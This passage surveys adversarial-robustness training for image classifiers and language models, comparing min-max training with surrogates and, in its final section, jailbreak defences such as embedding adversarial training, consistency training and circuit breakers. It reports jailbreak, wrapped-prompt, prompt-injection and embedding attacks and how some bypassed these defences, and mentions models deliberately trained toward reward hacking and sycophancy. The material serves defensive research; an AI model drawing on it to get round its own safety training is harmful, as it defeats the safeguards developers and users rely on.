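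This can happen even with a linear classifier and a perfect search. Robey and colleagues use three logits, −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, an input of (0, −1) and an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The first class is correct, and the logits before perturbation are 1, 0 and 0.

| Attacker maximises | New input | New logits | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | correct |
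| Lead of a wrong class | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | wrong |

With three classes, an attacker can increase cross-entropy by bringing the scores of both wrong classes closer to the correct class's score, but this causes an error only if one of them overtakes it. With two classes, increasing the loss can't conflict with causing an error, because the loss rises exactly when the margin falls.

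The worst-case cross-entropy is an upper bound on the robust error, so a low loss guarantees robustness. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that min-max training does not guarantee any improvement in robustness. Their objection matters when the loss is not low, which is usually the case on CIFAR-10.

### The non-zero-sum formulation

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Min-max training has this form because both sides use the same loss. Robey and colleagues give each side its own objective:

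attacker: max over δ and over wrong classes j of z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)

defender: min over the weights of the cross-entropy at the change the attacker found

If the attacker's maximum is positive, the change that achieves it causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed change does. The attacker's objective is therefore exact if the search finds the true maximum, but gradient steps on a deep network can't guarantee that.

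The method, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the change that gives a wrong class the largest lead over the correct one. On CIFAR-10, a ten-step search takes 90 input gradients per image instead of ten. The table gives accuracy in percent for an 18-layer network at 8/255. APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, and MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. "Best" is the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, and "last" is the checkpoint at the end of training.

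| Training | Clean: best | 40-step PGD: best | 40-step PGD: last | APGD: best | APGD: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 83.71 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES | 81.64 | 47.76 | 42.92 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| MART | 78.80 | 48.41 | 41.55 | 45.00 | 42.90 |
| BETA, ten steps | 85.37 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

BETA's clearest benefit is at the end of training. Networks trained with PGD, TRADES and MART lose 5 to 7 points of accuracy against 40-step PGD after their best checkpoint, a problem called robust overfitting. BETA networks lose at most half a point. This result fits Robey and colleagues' explanation that robust overfitting comes from the attacker's objective.

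Training with BETA instead of PGD gains little if one keeps the best checkpoint. Ten-step BETA and ten-step PGD are then level under APGD, and BETA leads by 1.7 points in clean accuracy. The baseline is also weak. The 18-layer network that You and Lee trained with ten-step PGD did better under the full AutoAttack than any network in this table did under APGD alone. Some figures also look odd. The last PGD and MART checkpoints did better under APGD than under 40-step PGD, although APGD is normally the stronger attack.

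BETA works well as a test of robustness. On nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack in about a fifth of the time. But a targeted version of APGD with the same number of steps was at least as strong on all nine, so BETA's strength seems to come mainly from targeting one class at a time.

The BETA formulation also does not solve the earlier problem. With two classes, the change that maximises the lead also maximises cross-entropy, so BETA training reduces to min-max training with the logistic loss and fails in the same way on the ball. Robey and colleagues leave a consistency analysis of BETA to future work.

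### Ranking two classifiers

Consistency is about the best achievable classifier, but in practice people also use the loss to compare two imperfect ones. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) asked which losses always rank classifiers in the same order as their robust error.

They study an attacker whose budget applies to the data set as a whole. The budget limits the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the attacker has to move the data, on average, to turn one distribution into another. When the distance's parameter p is 2, the average squared change must be at most ε², so the attacker can leave some images alone and change others by more than ε. With p = ∞, no image may change by more than ε, which is the usual budget.

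For every p, the only losses that always rank classifiers correctly are positive multiples of the classification error, with an optional offset for each label. This excludes every loss with a useful gradient. Le and colleagues also prove that, for cross-entropy and other common losses, at any budget, there are data on which a classifier with a robust error near 100% has a lower worst-case loss than one with a robust error of zero.

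A classifier can have a lower surrogate loss than another and still have a higher robust error. Suppose there are two classes and the surrogate is the logistic loss. A classifier with a margin of 0.001 at every allowed version of every input is never wrong, and its worst-case loss is 0.6926. Another classifier has a margin of −0.001 on 99% of the inputs and a huge positive margin on the rest. It is wrong 99% of the time, but its average loss is only about 0.99 × 0.6936, or 0.687.

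Both classifiers in the theorem are far from the lowest possible loss, which is zero on these data, and a classifier that approached zero would also be robust. The theorem also holds without an attacker, so it describes a limit of training losses in general, not a defect specific to min-max training. But it does mean that a lower adversarial loss is weak evidence that one network is more robust than another. Le and colleagues compared eight published CIFAR-10 networks with a reference network, and one of the eight had higher robust accuracy under their attack but also higher cross-entropy, for every p they tried.

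Their attack also shows how much robust accuracy depends on the definition of the budget. An 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with 84.59% clean accuracy kept 55.54% under AutoAttack with the usual limit of 8/255 per image. When the attacker could spread the same budget unevenly across images, with p = 2, accuracy fell to 25.19%. An earlier attack of this kind had reduced it to 46.71%.

### Objectives outside these theorems

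The consistency theorems concern the loss at the worst allowed change and assume that this maximum is computed exactly. Most of the surrogates in the earlier sections are different objectives.

The attribution-based upper bound and the quadratic logit bound are never below the worst-case loss when the search is exact, so a low value still caps the robust error. But the ball counterexample still applies to both, because the sign-changing scores move by only 2/n. This adds almost nothing to either bound, so both fall to ln 2 along with the worst-case loss.

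Search-free penalties are weaker surrogates because a low value does not bound the robust error. An input-gradient penalty cannot be consistent over unrestricted functions. A staircase function can approximate any score function as closely as desired, and its gradient is zero except at the jumps, so it reaches the lowest ordinary loss with no penalty. Its score can then be changed to 1 at some isolated points and −1 at others, so that every input has one of each within ε. If the data have a density, an example almost never falls exactly on such a point, so the loss and penalty stay the same. But an attacker can now reach a wrong answer from every input, so the robust error is 100%.

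A trained network isn't a staircase with isolated exceptions, and the measured robustness of gradient-penalised networks is real. But any guarantee for such a penalty would have to be an H-consistency result for a family of networks whose slope can't change much within the budget. Finlay and Oberman could only estimate that change, ω(ε), from samples.

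## How do the surrogates compare with min-max training in accuracy and cost?

Networks trained with a search for harmful changes have the highest robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The best search-free method is a few points behind on ImageNet and about nine points behind on CIFAR-10. However, the leading CIFAR-10 networks use TRADES rather than pure min-max training. TRADES keeps the search but maximises the divergence between outputs instead of the loss.

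### The best results so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks published networks by robust accuracy. Its top CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained this wide convolutional network on 300 million generated images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a vision transformer with 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack.

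Most of the transformer's robustness depends on generated data. A smaller version trained only on CIFAR-10's own images reached 56.85% under 40-step PGD, and it reached 73.77% when nine tenths of the training images came from a diffusion model. Size and training time added less. From a baseline of 71.31% under AutoAttack, a larger network gained 0.9 points and training three times as long gained 1.2. The record came from training the larger network five times as long.

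*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of published ImageNet networks under 1,000 PGD steps at 4/255. A large Swin transformer had 78.19% accuracy on clean images and 59.27% under attack, and a large convolutional network had 58.15% under attack. All but one of the paper's ImageNet figures were within a percentage point of AutoAttack's. The exception is probably a combination of two classifiers that kept 67.52%, since mixing outputs can mislead plain PGD.

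### What more compute would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted this formula to the adversarial loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. With good images, the best use of extra compute is to increase both N and D roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. Earlier record-setting networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. With the same compute, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for one with 267 million.

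The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed.

The test may be partly responsible for the limit on accuracy. Three of the researchers looked at the 2,629 altered images that the record network got wrong. Assuming they would have classified all the others correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, they concluded that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Leaving these out raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three members of the research team are a small sample, but the result suggests that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes the right answer, in which case no surrogate could reach 100% either.

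Later scaling studies cover text classifiers, where an attacker adds or replaces words. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training is needed to cut an attack's success rate on a spam classifier to 10%. The compute needed grew with network size N as N^0.60, so a network ten times as large needed about four times as much. As networks grew, this compute fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% of pretraining compute. When training used a weaker attack that picks random tokens, no network reached the 10% target. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that attackers gained more than defenders from extra compute at every size tested, though larger networks might eventually favour the defender. Neither study limits attacks by a norm, so neither contradicts the predicted plateau on CIFAR-10.

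### Single-step training

A surrogate that takes little compute has to compete with faster forms of min-max training as well as with the ten-step version. Single-step training takes 4 passes per batch, compared with 22 for ten-step training and 5 for an input-gradient penalty. The free training method of Shafahi and colleagues saves passes by using the gradients from each backward pass to update both the network and the attack. On RobustBench, its network scores 41.47%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' seven-step network of the same architecture.

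Single-step training risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of accuracy under multi-step attacks. Teymourian and colleagues took a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 and attacked it with single steps of other lengths. It did well at 6/255 but badly at 2/255. The network had learnt to classify correctly near the end of the training step but not at points along the way. The loss rises and then falls within the perturbation budget, so the full step lands past the peak. Accuracy on single-step adversarial examples can even exceed accuracy on clean images.

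Repairs include stronger random noise, penalties on curvature, and steps of varying length. SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates where the peak is. Let v be the slope of the loss at the end of a step divided by the slope at its start, both measured along the step. If the slope changes steadily over a step of length α₀, it reaches zero at

α* = α₀ / (1 − v)

If the slope goes from 10 to −6 over a step of 8/255, v is −0.6 and the peak is at 5/255. If the slope barely changes, v is close to 1 and the formula gives a very long step, which SORA caps. SORA averages v over recent batches and then moves each pixel by a random amount up to α*. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented collapse on several datasets and architectures with the same settings.

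In You and Lee's CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, the best repaired single-step method reached 48.41% robust accuracy, about the same as ten-step training at 48.33%. But at 16/255, the repaired methods that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested were more than six points behind ten-step training. Better training recipes also open a gap at 8/255. RobustBench lists the single-step network of Andriushchenko and Flammarion at 43.93% and the best 18-layer network trained without extra or generated images at 52.48%.

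### The surrogates side by side

The table gives a main result for each family, with accuracies in percent. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack unless the cell names another attack, and "certified" means proved. Multiples are relative to ordinary training of the same network. The hours come from You and Lee's experiments, and the CIFAR-10 figures for LLR and CURE come from RobustBench.

| Training | Dataset | Norm and budget | Clean | Robust or certified | Training cost | Search or proof |
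|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, transformer of Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 95.76 | 74.97 | ten steps, generated images | search |
| Min-max, 18 layers | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 81.53 | 48.33 | 2.34 hours | search |
| TRADES, 18 layers | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.11 | 50.16 | 3.50 hours | search |
| Single step with quadratic bound, 18 layers | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 80.76 | 47.00 | 0.70 hours | search |
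| BETA, 18 layers | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 85.37 | 44.32 (APGD) | 90 input gradients per image | search |
| LLR, wide network | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 86.28 | 52.84 | ten steps | search |
| ART (attributions) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 89.84 | 37.18 (PGD) | three steps and second derivatives | search |
| CURE, 18 layers | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 83.11 | 38.50 | 20 epochs after ordinary training | neither |
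| Logit squeezing, 18 layers | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | – | 0.0 (targeted PGD) | about 1× | neither |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.69 | 35.84 certified | attack and interval bound | both |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.84 | 40.39 certified | – | proof |
| Min-max, Swin-B | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 77.20 | 56.12 | 3.9× | search |
| Input-gradient penalty, Swin-B | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 77.78 | 51.58 | 2.5× | neither |
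| TRADES, transformer of Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 97.00 | 86.06 | ten steps, generated images | search |
| LipNeXt with generated images | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 certified | – | proof |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 certified | – | proof |
| Min-max, three steps | MNIST | ℓ2, 0.10 of image length | 99.43 | 92.75 | about 5% more than the next row | search |
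| Householder penalty | MNIST | ℓ2, 0.10 of image length | 99.53 | 88.47 | 2.8 PGD steps | neither |

The two Swin-B rows are the fairest comparison, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same network from the same starting point with both methods. Robust accuracy was 4.5 points lower with the penalty than with min-max training, and each batch took 37% less time.

Among the 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks, shortening the search for adversarial examples reduces accuracy much less than removing it. Single-step training with the quadratic bound is 1.3 points below ten-step training and takes 30% of the time. CURE is almost ten points below ten-step training, and the gradient-penalised network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, at 39.60%, is almost nine points below. These figures come from different experiments, so different training recipes may explain part of the gap. Even so, saving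 computation is a weak argument for a search-free penalty at this budget, since the penalty takes more passes than a single-step search. Stability is a better argument, because single-step training collapsed on Swin-B and training with the penalty didn't.

Provable robustness comes with much lower clean accuracy. SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39%, which no attack within the budget can lower. This is less than four points below the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack, but SortNet's clean accuracy is 32 points lower.

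LipNeXt's certificates are for the ℓ2 norm, so they can't be compared fairly with min-max training in ℓ∞, and even the ℓ2 comparison is rough. The transformer keeps 86.06% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies only 55.8% at the easier budget of 108/255, or 0.42. The first figure is accuracy under attack and the second is the share of predictions proven correct and robust, so part of the 30-point gap may be robust predictions that the certificate can't verify. The attribution studies used PGD rather than the stronger AutoAttack, so their figures are probably somewhat too high.

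### What the table hides

The training recipe can matter more than the objective. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) set an ImageNet record of 38.61% under AutoAttack with a Swin-B trained for ten epochs with five PGD steps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached 56.12% by adversarially training the same architecture with only three PGD steps, but for 100 epochs and from an already trained network. Their gradient penalty, which needs no search for adversarial examples, would have beaten the 2022 record by 13 points, and so would have looked better than min-max training if compared only with that record.

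ImageNet baselines often use short searches because long ones take a lot of compute. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) trained with two steps and tested with 40. A longer search might strengthen the three-step baseline in the table, in which case dropping the search on ImageNet would lose more than 4.5 points.

Data and architecture account for still larger differences. The current record is 31 points above the network of Mądry and colleagues, and the record network was still trained by searching for adversarial examples. Nobody appears to have trained CURE or an input-gradient penalty on tens of millions of generated images, so the CIFAR-10 figures for these methods may understate what they could achieve.

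A standard attack can also overstate the robustness of a defence it isn't suited to. RobustBench lists an add-on that removes small variations in a network's internal features. It raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' record network under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that works around the add-on reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the AutoAttack accuracy without it. The accuracy of another defence, based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers also used adversarial examples from the network it was built on.

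Relying on one attack is even riskier. In tests by Doldo and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 transformer kept 70.09% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of APGD but only 59.05% under plain PGD. RobustBench lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 57.58%. Thorough tests take a lot of compute, so researchers may be tempted to stop early. Attacking the large Swin network on ImageNet took 29.4 million PGD steps. Doldo and colleagues reduced this to 2.6 million, with identical results, by stopping the attack on an image once PGD returned to a point it had already visited. This happens often on robust images, and PGD with a fixed step size can only repeat itself afterward.

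### Robustness claims without adversarial training

Two 2026 proposals report high robustness from training without adversarial examples. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers by rewarding correct guesses. The network samples a class from its own predicted probabilities, with some extra random guesses, and is updated only when the guess is right. On average, each update is therefore the usual cross-entropy update multiplied by the probability of guessing correctly. Although this objective doesn't involve nearby images, a six-layer CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 56%, while its clean accuracy fell by two to three points.

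Adversarial examples made against ordinary networks still fooled the network trained with this method. Zou and colleagues found that its gradients were small and changed direction erratically, and concluded that the harmful changes still existed but were harder for an attack to find. This is gradient masking, so the 56% isn't comparable with the robust accuracies in the table. Zou and colleagues recommend combining the method with adversarial training, and report that the combination did better than ordinary adversarial training under gradient-based, transferred and query-based attacks.

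The second proposal is harder to judge. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a network from oscillators, small rotating vectors that synchronise with their neighbours. They trained it first to predict one view of an image from another, then to classify. The oscillators start in random positions, so the same image can give different outputs. To account for this, they used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random starts. The network's accuracy under this attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 76.63%, higher than that of any other network in the table at that budget.

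A weaker attack reduced the oscillator network's accuracy more than AutoAttack did. It used adversarial examples made against a separate ResNet-50, without any access to the oscillator network, and lowered accuracy to 70.59%. AutoAttack had therefore missed harmful changes to the images, and the true robust accuracy can't be above 70.59%. It could be lower still if each image were scored under whichever attack worked best on it. The prediction stage added 11.7 points to the oscillator network's accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 3.5 against the transferred examples.

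The oscillator network leads adversarial training by 1.7 points in the ℓ∞ norm but trails it by at least 7.5 points in the ℓ2 norm. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the oscillator network had 78.52% accuracy on the transferred examples, while the transformer of Wu and colleagues had 86.06% under AutoAttack.

RobustBench restricts entries that use randomness when they classify, because such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower their reported robust accuracy, and they don't present the result as a matched comparison with adversarial training. The effect is also fragile, since changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy from 86.81% to 92.06% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues can't yet predict which settings will be robust. A more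 convincing test would attack the network with adversarial examples generated from several adversarially trained networks and from copies of the network with fixed starting positions.

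## Do surrogate objectives work for language models?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak is a prompt worded to get an answer anyway. Surrogate objectives can make jailbreaks succeed much less often, with far less computation than searching for harmful prompts at every training step. But in several cases, models have proved less robust under stronger tests than was first claimed, and none of these objectives provides any guarantee about untested prompts.

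*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as one minus the highest risk under any admissible attack. Deciding which attacks are admissible is hard because text has no natural equivalent of a norm ball. The number of words changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it with entirely different words. *MixAT* (2025) separates attacks that rephrase a prompt, attacks that change its tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), and attacks that shift the vectors representing those tokens inside the model. Of the things these attacks change, only the vectors have a useful norm.

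Searching over tokens is slow because tokens can't be changed in small steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. The desired behavior is also less precisely defined than a class label. A model should refuse a harmful request however someone phrases it, many different replies count as refusals, and the model should still answer harmless requests that look harmful. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and measure ordinary usefulness separately. Another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful.

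### Min-max training on embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, keep the inner search but move it to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. Gradient steps work there as they do on pixels. For a harmful prompt x, the search looks for a shift δ that makes a harmful reply ŷ more likely, moving each token's embedding by at most ε. If y is a safe reply, training then minimises

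−log P(y | x + δ) + log P(ŷ | x + δ)

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The method CAT also includes a loss on ordinary conversations, because otherwise the model can learn to refuse everything. A second method, CAPO, doesn't need this data. It measures both probabilities relative to the original model's, which discourages the trained model from drifting far from the original.

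R2D2, an earlier method that searches over tokens, needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each attack. The embedding search needs ten of each, and R2D2's whole training run takes at least 299 times as much computation. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, one kind of text attack succeeded on 40% of requests after R2D2 and 10% after CAT. The smaller Phi-3-mini resisted all three main text attacks after CAPO, though the tests covered only 40 harmful requests. CAPO fine-tuning without the search gave no robustness. One search step gave about as much robustness as ten but left the model slightly less useful.

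Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack. Their p-value is consistent with a comparison of only about four models, so the link is less certain than the high correlation makes it seem.

Larger values of ε made models more robust but less useful, and common benchmarks can miss this loss of usefulness. For example, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", apparently because harmful requests in its training data had the same grammatical form. Benchmarks without the usual chat format did not reveal this problem.

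Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to hidden layers as well. A version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps to shift activations at four depths. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that such training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce usefulness.

### Consistency training

A model that complies with a jailbreak will often refuse the same request when it is stated plainly. Consistency training uses that refusal as the training target, so nobody has to write one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested two versions of this method at Google DeepMind. Both use pairs of prompts, each with a clean request x and a wrapped version x̃ that surrounds the request with text such as a role-play.

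Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the output. The original model writes a reply y to the clean prompt, and training minimises

−log P(y | x̃)

This is ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers. Logit pairing did something similar for image classifiers.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal states. It minimises the average, over layers and token positions, of

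‖h(x̃) − h₀(x)‖²

where h is the activation vector in the model being trained and h₀ is the fixed one from the original model. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable.

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching activations could reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model, copying the clean prompt's activations into the wrapped prompt raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 49% to 86%.

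For jailbreaks, they wrapped harmful requests in several ways and kept the pairs where the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The method therefore still needs successful attacks, but it finds them once, before training. The table gives results for two of the five models, in percent. The last two columns show how often a model answered harmless requests that look harmful.

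| Model and training | Attack success: ClearHarm | Attack success: WildguardTest | Answered: XSTest | Answered: WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| with ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| with BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| with ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| with BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

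BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Milder settings reduced these refusals but stopped fewer jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues describe ACT as having virtually no effect on harmless requests, although Gemini's answer rate on XSTest fell by eight percentage points, which is only seven of 86 prompts.

ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally. On Gemma 3 27B, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 67.8% to 80.1% with ACT and to 79.5% with BCT. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also rose slightly with both. The methods work differently, since BCT moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart.

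### Newer models and stronger attacks

These tests used fixed collections of jailbreaks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) instead trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and allowed it 40 attempts per request. The paper tested five open models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each defence used about 100 jailbreak pairs and 100 ordinary prompts. The table gives percentages.

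| Model | Attack success: original | ACT | BCT | MMLU: original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 83.1 | 75.2 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0 | 30 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 14 | 36 | 60.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 33 | 57 | 69.6 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 0 | 15 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 73.5 |

ACT was the stronger defence here, reversing the earlier result, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Shah and colleagues explain that BCT trains on the whole written reasoning, so its refusals may depend on that reasoning going well, while ACT acts on about six formatting tokens just before the reasoning starts. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version that favoured answering, ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most BCT models complied.

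Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 51% of requests and the trained attacker on only 36%. The attacker must therefore have missed prompts that work, so its success rate understates the worst case.

Both methods did much worse against prompt injection, in which the text the model is processing contains instructions. On Qwen3-8B, fixed attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time after training with either method, but a trained attacker succeeded on 59.3% of examples against the ACT model and 94.4% against the BCT model.

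Another version trains on the model's current replies instead of a fixed set. In on-policy consistency training, which Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) introduced in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, the model answers the wrapped prompt, and each token y_t of its reply receives a penalty of

log P(y_t | x̃) − log P₀(y_t | x)

where P₀ is the original model's probability and both terms also condition on the reply so far. If the wrapped prompt gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and the original model gives it 0.01 after the clean prompt, the penalty is ln 60, or about 4.1. Training takes more computation because the model has to write new replies at every step.

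Trained attackers succeeded on none of the held-out requests on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 12% after BCT. On Qwen3-8B they succeeded on 1%, compared with 4% after BCT. On gpt-oss-20b the two methods were equally robust, but BCT reduced accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions.

The two studies' results for BCT differ considerably. On Qwen3-8B, attack success was 4% in one and 30% in the other, and Shah and colleagues saw only a small drop in accuracy on GPT-OSS-20B. They added a loss term on ordinary prompts, which they found especially helpful for BCT. The studies also used different judges and thresholds for a harmful answer, so their figures are hard to compare. All these models are small, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

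The best place to enforce consistency depends on the problem. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added losses that match attention weights or the hidden values of feed-forward layers. Both beat BCT on sycophancy. But when users repeatedly rejected a model's answers, every activation-based loss made its replies sound more distressed, while BCT nearly eliminated the distress.

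Consistency training also relies on the behaviour it spreads being good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven methods to 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, but increased sycophancy in most runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency removes fragile bad behaviour and strengthens stable bad behaviour. The consistency term in TRADES has a related weakness.

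### Representation rerouting

Consistency training pulls internal states or outputs together. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, do the opposite on harmful text and push its internal states away from where they were. They call the method representation rerouting and the result a circuit breaker. Let h₀ be the original model's activation vector and h the new one. The two losses are

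rerouting loss = max( 0, cos(h, h₀) ), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h − h₀‖₂, on ordinary text

If h₀ is (3, 4), a new vector of (6, 8) points in the same direction and has a rerouting loss of 1. A vector of (4, −3) is at right angles to h₀ and has a loss of zero. The model then can't continue the harmful text as before, and its output tends to become incoherent or turn into a refusal. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both losses.

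The harmful set contains harmful replies, often without the requests that led to them, because a request might trigger a refusal. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that look harmful, and, for Llama 3, examples of refusals. Training needs no attacks. The table shows attack success in percent, averaged over ten test conditions, and scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten.

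| Model | Attack success: original | Rerouted | MT-Bench: original | Rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.7 | 9.8 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.1 | 3.8 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

A Mistral model trained with R2D2 had an average attack success rate of 31.7% and scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. It did better than the rerouted model against the attack used in its training, which succeeded 7.8% of the time compared with 11.2% for the rerouted model. Rerouting raised Llama 3's refusal rate on ordinary requests from 2.2% to 6.2%, and it protected less well against kinds of harm unlike those in the training set.

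The average included an attack on the embeddings, which succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) raised both figures to 100% with a better version of the same attack. The attack can move the embeddings any distance, so its success is less surprising than it would be under a tight limit. It also requires access to the model's weights. The result shows that the first test was too weak, but it doesn't show that every text attack works. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites further evidence that attacks designed for a particular defence systematically bypass defences based on internal representations.

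Usefulness scores may also depend on which copy of the model is tested. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the published Llama 3 circuit breaker scored 0.76 points above the original model on its version of MT-Bench, an unusual gain for safety training. A model retrained with the official recipe scored 0.18 points below the original.

### Why none of these losses gives a bound

A low value of any of these losses doesn't limit how much the model's behaviour can change when the prompt changes. BCT and rerouting compute their losses on particular training texts. A Lipschitz limit can't extend those results to other prompts as it does for images, because no known distance keeps all harmful rephrasings close together and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

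ACT doesn't guarantee the same reply even for a training pair with zero loss. It matches activations only at the end of the prompt, and the model can still attend to the wrapping text while it writes the reply. Irpan and colleagues give this as one reason copying activations left 14% of answers uncorrected. Rerouting doesn't guarantee the output either, because a right angle between two internal states at chosen layers doesn't determine what later layers will produce.

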